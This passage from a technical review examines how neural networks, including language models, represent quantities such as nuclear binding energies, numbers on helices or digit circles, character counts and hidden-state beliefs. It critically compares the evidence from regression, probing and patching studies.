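The formula that Kitouni and colleagues obtained by symbolic regression can be partly interpreted in physical terms. Its coefficient a_1 is −88,062.52 keV, and multiplying this by −0.09 gives about 7,926 keV per proton or neutron, which is close to the average binding energy. The Z² term reduces this energy as the proton number rises, as electrical repulsion would.

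Its error of about 4,600 keV is lower than the mass formula's 8,000 keV, but Richardson and colleagues report only about 3,000 keV for the same formula. The figures come from different sets of nuclei. The 2024 dataset includes very light nuclei, which a liquid drop describes poorly, and its full version of 3,363 nuclei also includes estimated values. The 2025 set excludes light nuclei and those whose mass uncertainty exceeds 100 keV.

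The choice of nuclei may not account for the whole gap. If the mass formula has an error of 3 MeV on 2,325 of the 3,363 nuclei, its error on the other 1,038 must be about 14 MeV to give 8 MeV overall. The coefficients may also differ. Kitouni and colleagues refitted the linear coefficients of the symbolic formula to their data but do not say that they refitted those of the mass formula.

Other sources agree with the lower figure. *Bridging Theory and Data* (Lu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) puts the mass formula's accuracy at around 3 MeV, and Dang and colleagues found 3.14 MeV on 71 newly measured nuclei. The symbolic formula's apparent advantage is not established, but its larger error (4,600 keV against about 3,000 keV) doesn't show that it is worse either. Settling the question would require refitting both formulas to the same nuclei and testing them on others.

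### Building the structure in

One can also build known terms into the network instead of looking for them after training. The network of Zai and colleagues combines a smooth part, a coarse two-dimensional grid, a part for parity, and a part that is exactly a number for each Z plus a number for each N. Its error on 122 newly measured nuclei was 0.728 MeV, compared with 1.232 MeV for an ordinary network of equal size.

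Even then, the parts do not have a unique meaning. Zai and colleagues point out that training determines only their sum, so the smooth part can absorb local details and the others can absorb some of the general trend. They reduce this ambiguity by training the smooth part first and then alternating between the parts. The components of an ordinary network are ambiguous in the same way, since training assigns no role to each direction.

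Dang and colleagues measured how stable such a decomposition is across training runs. Their network predicts the residuals of the liquid-drop formula as a weighted sum of five quantities from the theory of nuclear symmetries, with weights that depend on Z and N. In all 30 runs, the same two quantities contributed most, and the full ranking was the same in 27. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 study reports a comparable check on its penultimate-layer components.

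Ranking inputs by importance is simpler still but less informative. Lu and colleagues trained a small network to correct WS4, reducing the model's error on held-out nuclei from 0.286 MeV to 0.205 MeV. Proton number was the most important of the network's four inputs. This suggests that something related to protons is wrong in WS4 but, unlike the additive pattern, does not show the form of the error.

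### Radii and nuclear shape

In *Learning Nuclear Structure with AI*, Giacalone, Trifinopoulos and Williams (September 2026) used the original multi-task design to study charge radii, which the 2023 network already predicted, and added B(E2), a transition strength that indicates how far a nucleus is from spherical. They tested each measured nucleus with networks trained without its target value. For B(E2), they also withheld closely related quantities for the test nuclei.

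| Quantity | Measured nuclei | Error when trained on that quantity alone | Error when trained on many quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge radius (femtometres) | 868 | 0.0760 | 0.0147 |
| B(E2) (e²b²) | 433 | 0.295 | 0.192 |

The improvement shows that other nuclear data contain information about size and shape, but not what that information is. Giacalone and colleagues say they have not yet established how the correlations behind these predictions arise in the representation. The helices came from networks trained on binding energy, and structure in this family changes with the training target, so the earlier explanations may not apply here.

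The network predicted a smooth curve with narrow error bars for the radii of light mercury isotopes, which in fact alternate strongly between even and odd neutron numbers. It also missed the sudden change of shape in zirconium between 58 and 60 neutrons. Giacalone and colleagues propose finding out which additional measurements encode these effects. They also suggest using the geometry of the embeddings to predict where the network will be wrong, building on the link between order and accuracy that Kitouni and colleagues reported in 2024.

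## A worked case on numbers in language models

Addition problems test a fitted curve better than binding energies do, because each problem has one right answer and researchers can measure how far substituting the curve moves a model towards that answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran this test and concluded that language models store numbers on a helix. Other researchers have explained similar models with a straight line, a circle for each digit, or a large collection of separate rules.

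### Finding the periods

The study tests GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the 10,000 sums a + b with a and b from 0 to 99. All three models have a single token for each number from 0 to 99, and they answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums correctly, respectively. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, whose feed-forward layers are simpler than Llama's.

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with the output of GPT-J's first layer, because earlier work had found that this layer matters for numerical tasks. On the numbers 0 to 360, the first principal component jumps sharply at 100. They took this as a sign that the model stores three-digit numbers differently, so they fitted only the numbers 0 to 99, where the first component is nearly linear.

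They looked for periods by treating each of the vector's 4,096 entries as a signal that varies with the number. They took the Fourier transform of each signal and averaged the magnitudes of the transforms over all entries. The average peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They also included period 100 because its component was large and people write numbers in base 10.

The evidence for period 100 is weaker than that for the short periods, because any smooth open sequence of 100 items has a component with about one full wave. Smoothness alone cannot produce a separate peak at period 10.

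### The nine functions at 37

The helix has one linear function, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. At a = 37, the linear function is 37, and the table gives the values of the other eight. The last column shows how far a point on a circle of radius 1 moves when a goes from 37 to 38.

| Period | Angle | Cosine | Sine | Distance from 37 to 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | −1 | 0 | 2 |
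| 5 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 133.2° | −0.68 | 0.73 | 0.06 |

Every number that ends in 7 has the same values in the first three rows, so only period 100 and the linear function distinguish 37 from 87. Period 100 alone could in principle identify all 100 numbers, but neighbours are so close together on its circle that a little noise would confuse 37 with 38. The short periods distinguish such neighbours. The period-2 sine is zero for every whole number, so only eight functions contribute to the fit.

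Before the regression, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the vectors to 100 principal components, and afterwards they converted the fitted weights back to 4,096 dimensions. The reduction should lose no information. Because a comes before b in the prompt, the vector at a's token cannot depend on b. There are therefore only 100 different vectors, one for each value of a, and after centring they span at most 99 dimensions.

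The regression does not separate the linear function from the sine of period 100 very well. Over the numbers 0 to 99, a and sin(2πa/100) have a correlation of −0.78, so a larger weight on one can partly replace the other. In the fitted weights, the columns for these two functions also point in similar directions, while the other columns are nearly perpendicular. The data therefore support the circles more firmly than the line that turns them into a helix.

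### Patching the fit into the model

For each of the patching tests described earlier, Kantamneni and Tegmark used 100 pairs of sums that the model answers correctly and measured how much the substituted vector for a raised the logit of a + b. A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities. The table shows the average rise for GPT-J at the layer where each version works best. "Circles" means the helix without its linear function.

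| Task | Original vector | Helix | Circles | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5, for even a | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

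On addition, the polynomial performs far worse than the helix, so the model needs the helix's periodic part. The winning fit uses all four periods, which allows only one combination, so it was not selected from many candidates. For fits with fewer periods, the combination with the best patching score was chosen.

The held-out and shuffled-number controls described earlier also support the helix. Another check was to fit a period-100 helix without any number ending in 3 and then project those numbers onto it. The missing numbers fell roughly where they belonged, with 93 between 89 and 95, but any smooth arrangement would pass this check.

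They also removed the helix subspace from the vector for *a*. This damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector, so addition depends on something in that subspace. The patching results link addition to the helix in particular.

### One vector, several tasks

The three tasks on which the helix does worse than the principal components are informative because GPT-J processes text from left to right, so its vector for a number cannot depend on what follows. In the first five tasks, the words before a are the same and the operator comes after it, so the vector for 37 is identical in 37 + b, 37 − 23 and 37 × 1.5. The scores on these tasks can differ only because later layers use different information from that vector, or because the tasks cover different numbers.

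Addition and subtraction require the exact last digit of a, which the helix's short periods supply. Rounded division by 5 depends mainly on the size of a, since 35 to 39 all give 7. That would explain why the polynomial does as well as the helix on division, and why the principal components, which capture the directions of greatest variance, do better than both.

The multiplication-by-1.5 task includes only even numbers, which puts the helix at a disadvantage. For even numbers, the period-2 cosine is always 1 and the period-2 sine is always 0, so the helix fit has only seven useful functions, while the comparison uses nine principal components. The helix falls short of the principal components by 1.49, which seems too much for the two missing functions to explain.

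In x − a = 0, the answer is a itself, so the model only has to copy it. The helix achieves 68% of the original vector's effect, and the principal components achieve 71%. Copying can use any feature that identifies the token, including those with no arithmetic meaning, and both nine-dimensional representations evidently lose much of this information.

The helix is therefore a good description of the part of a number's vector used in addition and subtraction, but a poorer description of the whole vector. Kantamneni and Tegmark reach a similar conclusion and suggest that other tasks use additional structure.

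### From two numbers to their sum

When GPT-J adds two numbers, a and b, a helix in a + b with nine functions fits some layers at the "=" token better than 27 principal components do, as measured by patching. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to that token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

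The model relies mainly on relatively few of its components to add a and b. Twenty of the 448 attention heads account for 84% of the heads' combined effect. With 1% of the feed-forward neurons active and the others fixed at their average values, the model still solves 80% of the sums. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of those neurons with fitted linear functions and waves in a, b and a + b, about 75% of the performance remained.

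They conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, but say they could not isolate the multiplication step. Their evidence therefore covers only the calculation's inputs and outputs. The pizza algorithm also ends with waves in a + b, so finding the sum's helix does not show which algorithm produced it. The fit at the "=" token was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which they suspect uses additional methods.

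### Could a straight line do the work?

A line is the simplest alternative to the helix. If the model stored each number as a position along one direction, it could add two numbers by adding their positions. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this on GPT-J by fitting a line to the first 50 principal components for the numbers 0 to 99. The fit had an R² of 0.997, but adding along the line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100. GPT-J itself got over 80% of them right.

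The line fits closely, but its errors are still too large for accurate addition. The numbers 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of 28.9, and the line leaves 0.3% of their variance unexplained, so a typical reading is off by 28.9 × √0.003 ≈ 1.6. The test compares the sum of two readings with a third, which raises the typical error to about 2.7. A normally distributed error of that size falls within half a unit of zero only about 15% of the time.

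The models' mistakes are also evidence against a line. A noisy line would mostly produce answers that are off by 1 or 2, but when GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. A failure to carry does not seem to explain the low answers, because answers 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports the same kind of error in Llama 3 8B. When the model added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. Levy and Geva also asked it which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in one digit. It was wrong for 6% of pairs that differed in the units digit, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. If the model represented numbers as points on a line, pairs that differ in the hundreds digit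 should be by far the easiest to tell apart.

The line is still present in GPT-J. The first component is nearly linear, and adding the linear function to the circles improves the patching score from 6.83 to 7.21. But the line is too imprecise to be the main method for exact sums.

### Digit circles or a helix

Levy and Geva propose that models represent each digit on its own circle of ten positions. They trained linear probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 to map a number's vector to a point on each digit's circle, then tested the probes on the other 200. Averaged over the later layers, the probes recovered every digit of a number with accuracy 0.91 in Llama 3 8B and 0.92 in Mistral 7B. In most other bases, accuracy was below 0.2. Mistral splits numbers into single digits and Llama does not, so the tokenizer alone cannot explain the result.

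The digit account and the helix are identical for the units digit, because a circle for the last digit is a circle of period 10. They differ on the tens digit. The digit account places the numbers 30 to 39 at the same point on the tens circle, 108 degrees, while the helix's period-100 circle spreads them from 108 to 140.4 degrees.

The probes would nevertheless succeed on either arrangement, so their high accuracy cannot distinguish separate digits from a smooth helix. A fitted linear map can rotate the period-100 circle back by 16.2 degrees, the average offset within a group of ten. Every number then lies within 16.2 degrees of its tens digit's position. Digits are 36 degrees apart, so rounding to the nearest one gives the right digit for all 100 numbers.

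Levy and Geva's intervention does not distinguish digit circles from a period-100 circle either. They moved a number to the opposite side of one digit's circle, which should change that digit by 5, for example turning 375 into 325. A half turn on a period-100 circle should produce the same change. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half, while a similar intervention along a line gave the exact number in under 1%. The circles affect the answer, but most interventions did not produce the exact number, and Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may hold other copies of it.

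Two measurements could distinguish the accounts. If the helix account is right, a noisy probe for the tens digit should fail mainly on numbers that end in 0 or 9, because they lie only 1.8 degrees from the boundary between two tens digits. If the digit account is right, the vectors for 39 and 40 should be farther apart than those for 38 and 39, because both circles turn between 39 and 40. On an exact helix, the distance between consecutive numbers is always the same.

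### A bag of heuristics

The most serious challenge to the helix comes from evidence about individual neurons. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that models have no single method for arithmetic and instead rely on many simple rules, each of which slightly raises the scores of suitable answers. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. The paper also reports similar findings for Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

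They used patching to find the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers, separately for each of the four operations. They then checked which problems activated each neuron and compared these with a list of rules, such as "the first number is even". A neuron matched a rule if the two sets of problems overlapped by more than 60%. By this criterion, 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule.

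Removing all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and reduced accuracy on other problems by less. Accuracy on a particular problem fell much further when the researchers removed neurons whose rules all applied to it than when they removed the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

Much of this is compatible with a helix. A neuron that responds whenever the result ends in 4 follows a rule, but its input could also come from the period-10 circle. A neuron that takes a slow wave as input and responds only above a threshold will be active over a range of results. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features play a part but consider them an incomplete explanation. They also note that they wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons, so the categories reflect patterns that people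 recognize easily.

The accounts predict different effects when neurons are removed or the mechanism is reused on other problems. If neurons are unrelated rules, removing a few should weaken the right answer on the problems they cover, without favouring any particular wrong answer. If they jointly represent periodic functions of the sum, removing the period-2 neurons should move the answer to a neighbouring number of the wrong parity. A common mechanism should also work for problems that contain no numerals.

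### Months and weekdays pass through base 10

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions on Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not rotate August by half a turn, even though models represent months in a circle. Karkada and colleagues explained how this circle likely arises from word statistics.

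To find where this happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, the patching method described earlier. At the last token, they could replace the starting month almost perfectly just before the feed-forward block of layer 18. Just after the block, replacing the month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but they could now replace the answer. Plain addition showed the same pattern at the same layer.

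They then patched between tasks. When they inserted the layer-18 representation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as often as it answers month questions correctly without patching. When they patched from "six months after August" into a sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Counting both forms of the answer, it gave the expected number in over 60% of cases.

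The patched output also differed between questions with the same answer. March appeared as 3 in some questions and as 15 in others, so at this layer the model had not yet reduced the sum modulo 12. When the model answered a month question wrongly, as with "twenty months after October", patching still revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the error came from converting the sum back to a month.

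Probes recover the circle of months at the month's own token in every layer. At the last token, where the addition takes place, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. A researcher who plotted only the months would have found a real circle but guessed the wrong algorithm.

Distributed alignment search can find directions that a network does not normally use, as the earlier dispute about patching showed, but the transfer between separately trained tasks makes that unlikely here. Feucht and colleagues also trained probes for the sum's Fourier components on plain addition and used them to steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours. The answers moved to the predicted targets only when the researchers enlarged the circles tenfold, so these components may not control the answer alone.

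At layer 18, they identified 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the block, that write to the directions for the sum. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while keeping them and setting every other neuron in the block to zero reduced accuracy only to 86%. The neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle of its own period. The last three periods are ten times the first three, so they could describe the tens digit just as the first three describe the units digit. This makes the helix and digit accounts more compatible.

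These results favour waves over unrelated rules, at least for this step. Removing the two period-2 neurons moved probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, and the same neurons are used in all four tasks. But the two studies examined different amounts of the model. Nikankin and colleagues covered four operations across 16 layers and found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it. A small shared mechanism for addition could coexist with many separate rules elsewhere.

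The neurons also suggest how a model might perform the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J. In Llama's gated feed-forward layers, each neuron multiplies two values computed from its input. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one value varies with the starting month or hour and the other with the number to add. The clock algorithm requires this product. On plain addition, however, both values vary with both numbers, and Feucht and colleagues present the role of the product as a hypothesis. They also do not establish how the model converts 14 to February or whether other models work the same way.

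### Peaks, larger models and longer numbers

The Fourier peaks that started the analysis are less informative than they seem. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model and word embedding model examined. The same peaks appear without any model, in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

A peak at period 10 shows that the average vector depends on a number's last digit, but not that individual vectors fall into separate groups. Suppose a network stored each number from 0 to 99 as its units digit plus 100 times its tens digit, so that 37 becomes 307. The averages for the ten last digits would still differ, and the size of the peak depends only on those averages. But numbers ending in 7 would be scattered along the whole line among the others, so a linear probe could not pick them out.

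Trained models can also have a large peak at period 10 without a linear probe being able to recover a number's last digit. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and scored the probe on each from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect. The probe scored 85 on a transformer. It did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, even though the LSTM had a larger peak at period 10. Adding residual connections to the LSTM let the probe recover the last digit.

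Experiments that altered the training text showed that the useful structure depends on both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby. With every number replaced by a random one drawn at the usual frequencies, the peaks remained but the transformer's probe fell to chance. The probe scored 29 when whole sequences of numbers were moved into unrelated texts, and 45 when each training sequence contained at most one number.

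The result holds for much larger models. Probes for a number's remainder modulo 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, including for numbers that span several tokens. This is evidence that the models encode the remainders, but Fu and colleagues would need interventions like those on GPT-J and Llama to show that the larger models use these features to add.

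For long numbers, tokenization alone can produce the periods. The Llama 3 tokenizer splits nine-digit numbers into groups of three digits, so each group in the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, apart from the carry. When the researchers trained transformers from scratch on such sums, the models consistently learned periods 2, 5 and 10. When every number fitted in one token, the periods varied with the random seed and the training method, and probe accuracy stayed near chance. Models trained on base-15 sums learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10.

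### Digits on a prism

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares a small two-layer transformer that learned to multiply two four-digit numbers with one that did not. The model that failed was trained in the ordinary way and got the full answer right less than 1% of the time. Training for the other model began with the intermediate steps written out and removed a few more of them at each stage. By the end, that model reached 100% accuracy without writing any steps.

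In the last hidden layer of the successful model, the first three principal components place the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The first component separates even digits from odd ones, and the next two form a circle of period 5. Digits 2 and 7 therefore sit at matching corners of the two pentagons. Smoothness cannot explain the shape, because the first component alternates with every digit, which is the highest possible frequency. The failed model showed no obvious pattern.

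Bai and colleagues support the plot by fitting six functions to the ten digits: a constant, the period-2 wave, and the circles of periods 5 and 10. The median R² was 0.84 for the embeddings and 0.99 for the last layer. For comparison, these six functions would explain 5/9, or 56%, of the variance in ten random values on average. The paper also reports perfect fits when all the remaining waves are included. It describes that set as eight-dimensional, but the set contains ten functions, which can fit any ten values exactly.

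The comparison does not show that the prism made multiplication possible. The plots come from the answer's third digit from the right, which the failed model eventually learned to predict, though it never learned the four middle digits after that one. The prism therefore seems unnecessary even where the researchers found it, and they did not test it by intervention.

They attribute the failure instead to ordinary training, which did not lead the model to combine the many pairs of input digits that each middle digit depends on. When they added a training signal for the running sum of the products of these pairs, the same small architecture reached 99% accuracy.

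### Counting characters

Models also track quantities that never appear as numerals. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to compute how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens.

Researchers averaged the vectors after layer 2 for every character count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components carried 95% of the variance. On the first three components, the counts lie along a twisting curve that looks like a helix. A linear probe on single vectors still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a high R² does not prove that the counts lie along a straight line. If the counts were evenly spread, that R² would leave a typical error of about five characters, enough to misjudge whether a short word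 fits.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between a separate dimension for every count, which would take up too much space, and a single line, which would not keep nearby counts far enough apart. However, the averages of any smoothly changing quantity also form a curve with several waves, so the plot itself is weak evidence for this explanation.

The interventions provide stronger evidence. Removing the leading components from an early layer harmed the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size did not have this effect. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, the researchers replaced the average vector for that count with the average for another count. Changing only the six leading dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

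The model also has a similar curve for the width of the line. Some attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other when a certain number of characters remain, and several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate. Later layers therefore rotate a learned curve as part of the calculation for line breaks. Feucht and colleagues looked for this kind of rotation in the circle of months and did not find it.

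## Comparing hidden states with the variables of a known dynamical model

A dynamical model has variables that change over time, whereas the mass formula and the helix assign one fixed value to each item. The training data often omit some of the model's variables. For example, a network trained on the positions of a spring pendulum is never given its speed or the stiffness of its spring. To test whether the network has inferred such hidden variables, researchers compare its vector at each time step with the model's variables at the same step.

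### Many coordinates give the same predictions

Suppose the hidden state s follows a rule F, and a function g turns it into the observation y:

s_(t+1) = F(s_t), y_t = g(s_t)

Now take any invertible map T and let z = T(s). Then

z_(t+1) = T(F(T⁻¹(z_t))), y_t = g(T⁻¹(z_t))

A network that stores z makes the same predictions as one that stores s. Training on observations can therefore determine the hidden variables at best up to an invertible change of coordinates. For an object at distance r moving at velocity v, a network could store r + v and r − v, or r² and v³, and predict as well as if it stored r and v.

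*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) reports that a network trained on an object moving under gravity needed two hidden variables, both weighted sums of the object's distance and velocity. The paper also notes that another method can identify its hidden variable for gravity only up to a power.

If T is linear, regression and canonical correlations still find a perfect match, even if no single component resembles a single variable. If T is nonlinear, these methods can miss information that the hidden states fully contain. A linear fit can also succeed when the network has computed very little. For example, velocity is approximately (x_t − x_(t−1))/Δt, a weighted sum of two successive positions, so a network that only copied its last two position inputs would pass a linear test for velocity. A simple control is to run the same regression on the recent inputs.

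Additional assumptions reduce the number of possible coordinate systems. A small bottleneck, a layer with few units through which all information must pass, limits how many variables the network can store. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger et al., 2020) proves that if the answers depend on n degrees of freedom, the bottleneck needs at least n units. The proof requires the later layers to compute a smooth function, because otherwise the network could store all the variables in the digits of a single real number. Even with a bottleneck of the right size, the network can still represent the same variables along different axes.

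If the true variables vary independently across the training data, a penalty on dependence between units helps to fix the axes by discouraging most mixtures of those variables. However, independence alone cannot identify the variables if the network can also rescale them nonlinearly. Such a rescaling can give any continuous variable a normal distribution, and two independent normal variables of equal variance remain independent after any rotation.

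A sparsity penalty penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the units. This sum is 1 for the vector (1, 0) but 1.41 after a 45-degree rotation to (0.71, 0.71), so the penalty favours the original axes when variables are rarely active together. It helps little with position and velocity, which are almost always both nonzero.

### SciNet

In work first circulated in 2018, Iten and colleagues built SciNet, a network that compresses observations of a physical system into a few latent units. Its later layers take the values of those units and a question, such as where a pendulum will be at a given time, and compute the answer. The researchers then plotted each latent unit against the parameters physicists use.

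Each simulated pendulum run had 50 positions over five seconds, and only the spring constant κ and the damping factor b varied between runs. SciNet had three latent units and predicted positions with a typical error below 2% of the initial amplitude. One unit varied almost linearly with b, another varied almost linearly with κ, and the third stayed nearly constant.

The main text describes the stored parameters as frequency and damping, while the appendix describes them as κ and b. With a mass of 1 kg, the angular frequency is √(κ − b²/4). Over the ranges used, κ from 5 to 10 and b from 0.5 to 1, this differs from √κ by at most 2.5%, and √κ is nearly linear in κ. The two descriptions are therefore hard to tell apart in plots, and the predictions do not require either one in particular.

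In a second test, a free particle hits another particle fixed to a rotating rod. SciNet receives the motion before the collision and the free particle's path afterwards, and has to predict where the rotating particle goes. Its single latent unit stored the total angular momentum, and its prediction error was below 4% of the rod's length. Given the free particle's final path, the total angular momentum is the only number needed from before the collision to predict the rotating particle's position. With only one latent unit, an accurate network had to store some invertible function of that number, so the one-unit limit explains much of the result.

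The number of latent units can be informative even without a hypothesis about what they store. SciNet also predicted measurements on qubits, the basic units of quantum information. Its error stopped falling at two latent units for one qubit and six for two qubits. These numbers match the 2 × 2ⁿ − 2 real parameters that quantum theory uses to describe n qubits.

The last test used the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, simulated weekly over Copernicus's lifetime. Iten and colleagues required each of the two latent units to change by a constant amount at each step. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes moves backwards, so its angle cannot advance by a constant. Seen from the Sun, the planets do advance by constant angles because the simulation used circular orbits, with Earth moving about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars about 3.7. Any weighted sum of these two angles also advances by a constant,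 and SciNet stored such sums. It switched to a Sun-centred description because that description satisfied the simple law of motion the researchers had required.

Iten and colleagues report that SciNet worked on every example they tried, so they did not select only the successes. But they judged the matches from plots, without computing a score, and they left correlated parameters to future work. Real candidate variables are often strongly correlated, as they were in the nuclear mass formula.

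### Principal components of a material's memory

The force in a bent metal bar depends on how it was bent before. Engineers represent this past with history variables, such as plastic strain, the deformation that remains after the load is removed. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Mechanics*, Koeppe, Selzer and colleagues (2021) compared such variables with the principal components of recurrent networks, which update a memory vector at every time step.

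They generated 10,000 loading sequences of 10,000 steps for each material. For a material that deforms permanently, the stress is

σ = E(ε − ε_P)

where ε is the total strain, ε_P the plastic strain and E the stiffness. The best network was an LSTM with 52 units, and its mean squared error on test sequences was 4.4 × 10⁻⁵. When they applied PCA to its memory during one test sequence, the first component followed the plastic strain with the sign reversed.

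This match is less surprising than it looks, because plastic strain was one of the network's two training outputs. A linear layer had to produce it from the LSTM's output, so the memory was likely to contain it in a similar form. Koeppe and colleagues write that the components learned the plastic strain "without being trained directly". This is true of the components, but the network as a whole was trained to output plastic strain.

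The second material creeps under load, and its history variable is the stress σ₁ in a spring connected to a damper. The best network used another recurrent design, the gated recurrent unit, and reached a test error of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. Its first principal component did not follow σ₁, although σ₁ was also a training output. The component looked like a shifted and scaled exponential, and the paper concludes that the network had found the general closed-form solution instead of the variable used to generate the data.

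The equations do not support such a sharp contrast. When the applied stress σ is constant, σ₁ decays exponentially, with a time constant of τ₁(E + E₁)/E = 0.25 for the values used, and the strain is (σ − σ₁)/E. Every weighted sum of σ and σ₁ is then a shifted and scaled copy of the same exponential. The component could therefore be a weighted sum of the stress and the history variable, which is only a change of coordinates. Regressing the component on both would test this.

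Koeppe and colleagues show one sequence per material and give no measure of agreement, but conclude that they can rule out networks that reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. Ruling these out would require changing the memory and predicting the effect, or at least testing the fit on many sequences.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each move. Someone who sees only the tokens cannot be sure of the state, but can keep a belief, which is a probability for each state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers trained to predict the next token encode these beliefs.

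Their simplest example has three states. The state "zero" emits 0 and moves to "one", which emits 1 and moves to "random", which emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to "zero". If η is the current belief and T^(x) holds the probabilities of emitting x and moving to each state, the belief after token x is

η′ = ηT^(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT^(x))

Suppose all three states are equally likely and the first token is 1. The state "one" always emits 1 and then moves to "random", so the probability of seeing a 1 and now being in "random" is 1/3. The state "random" emits 1 half the time and then moves to "zero", so the probability of seeing a 1 and now being in "zero" is 1/6. Dividing both by their total of 1/2 gives probabilities of 2/3 for "random" and 1/3 for "zero". Repeating the calculation gives the following beliefs.

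| Tokens seen | "Zero" | "One" | "Random" | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three probabilities are never negative and always add up to 1, so every belief is a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty, and the starting belief is at the centre. The beliefs in this process occupy only seven points. In Mess3, the process used for the main experiment, the beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle.

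After training a transformer on Mess3, Shai and colleagues took its final residual-stream vectors a, which have 64 dimensions, and calculated the correct belief b for every input. They then fitted

b ≈ Wa + c

by linear regression. The predicted beliefs reproduced the fractal closely.

PCA would be the wrong method for this comparison. The beliefs need not account for most of the variance in the residual stream, and even if they did, PCA could return a stretched and rotated triangle, since it does not use information about which corner stands for which state. The regression uses the known beliefs to find the right plane and undo the distortion. But it tests only whether the vectors encode the beliefs, not how much of the variance the beliefs account for.

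Shai and colleagues ran several controls for artefacts. The fractal appeared gradually during training, so the architecture alone does not create it. A regression fitted on 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they assigned the beliefs to inputs at random, the regression placed every input near the centre of the triangle.

Regressing the beliefs directly on recent tokens would be a useful further control, because it would show how much the transformer adds. Recent tokens can form a fractal without any calculation of beliefs. For example, if each of three tokens stands for a corner of a triangle, and a weighted average gives each token half the weight of the one after it, the averages trace a Sierpinski triangle.

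A second process provides a stronger test, because different beliefs often give the same probabilities for the next token. In the table, the chance of a 0 is 1/2 before any tokens, after "1, 0" and after "0, 1", but the probabilities of later tokens differ. A network that stored only its prediction for the next token would represent these three cases identically.

The second process emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about its hidden state. Distances between the transformer's encoded beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. The encoding therefore contains information about tokens beyond the next one. No single layer contained all of this information, and the regression succeeded only when it received the vectors from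 all layers together. Using all layers gives the regression several times as many weights, so the held-out and shuffled controls would be especially valuable, but the main text describes them only for Mess3.

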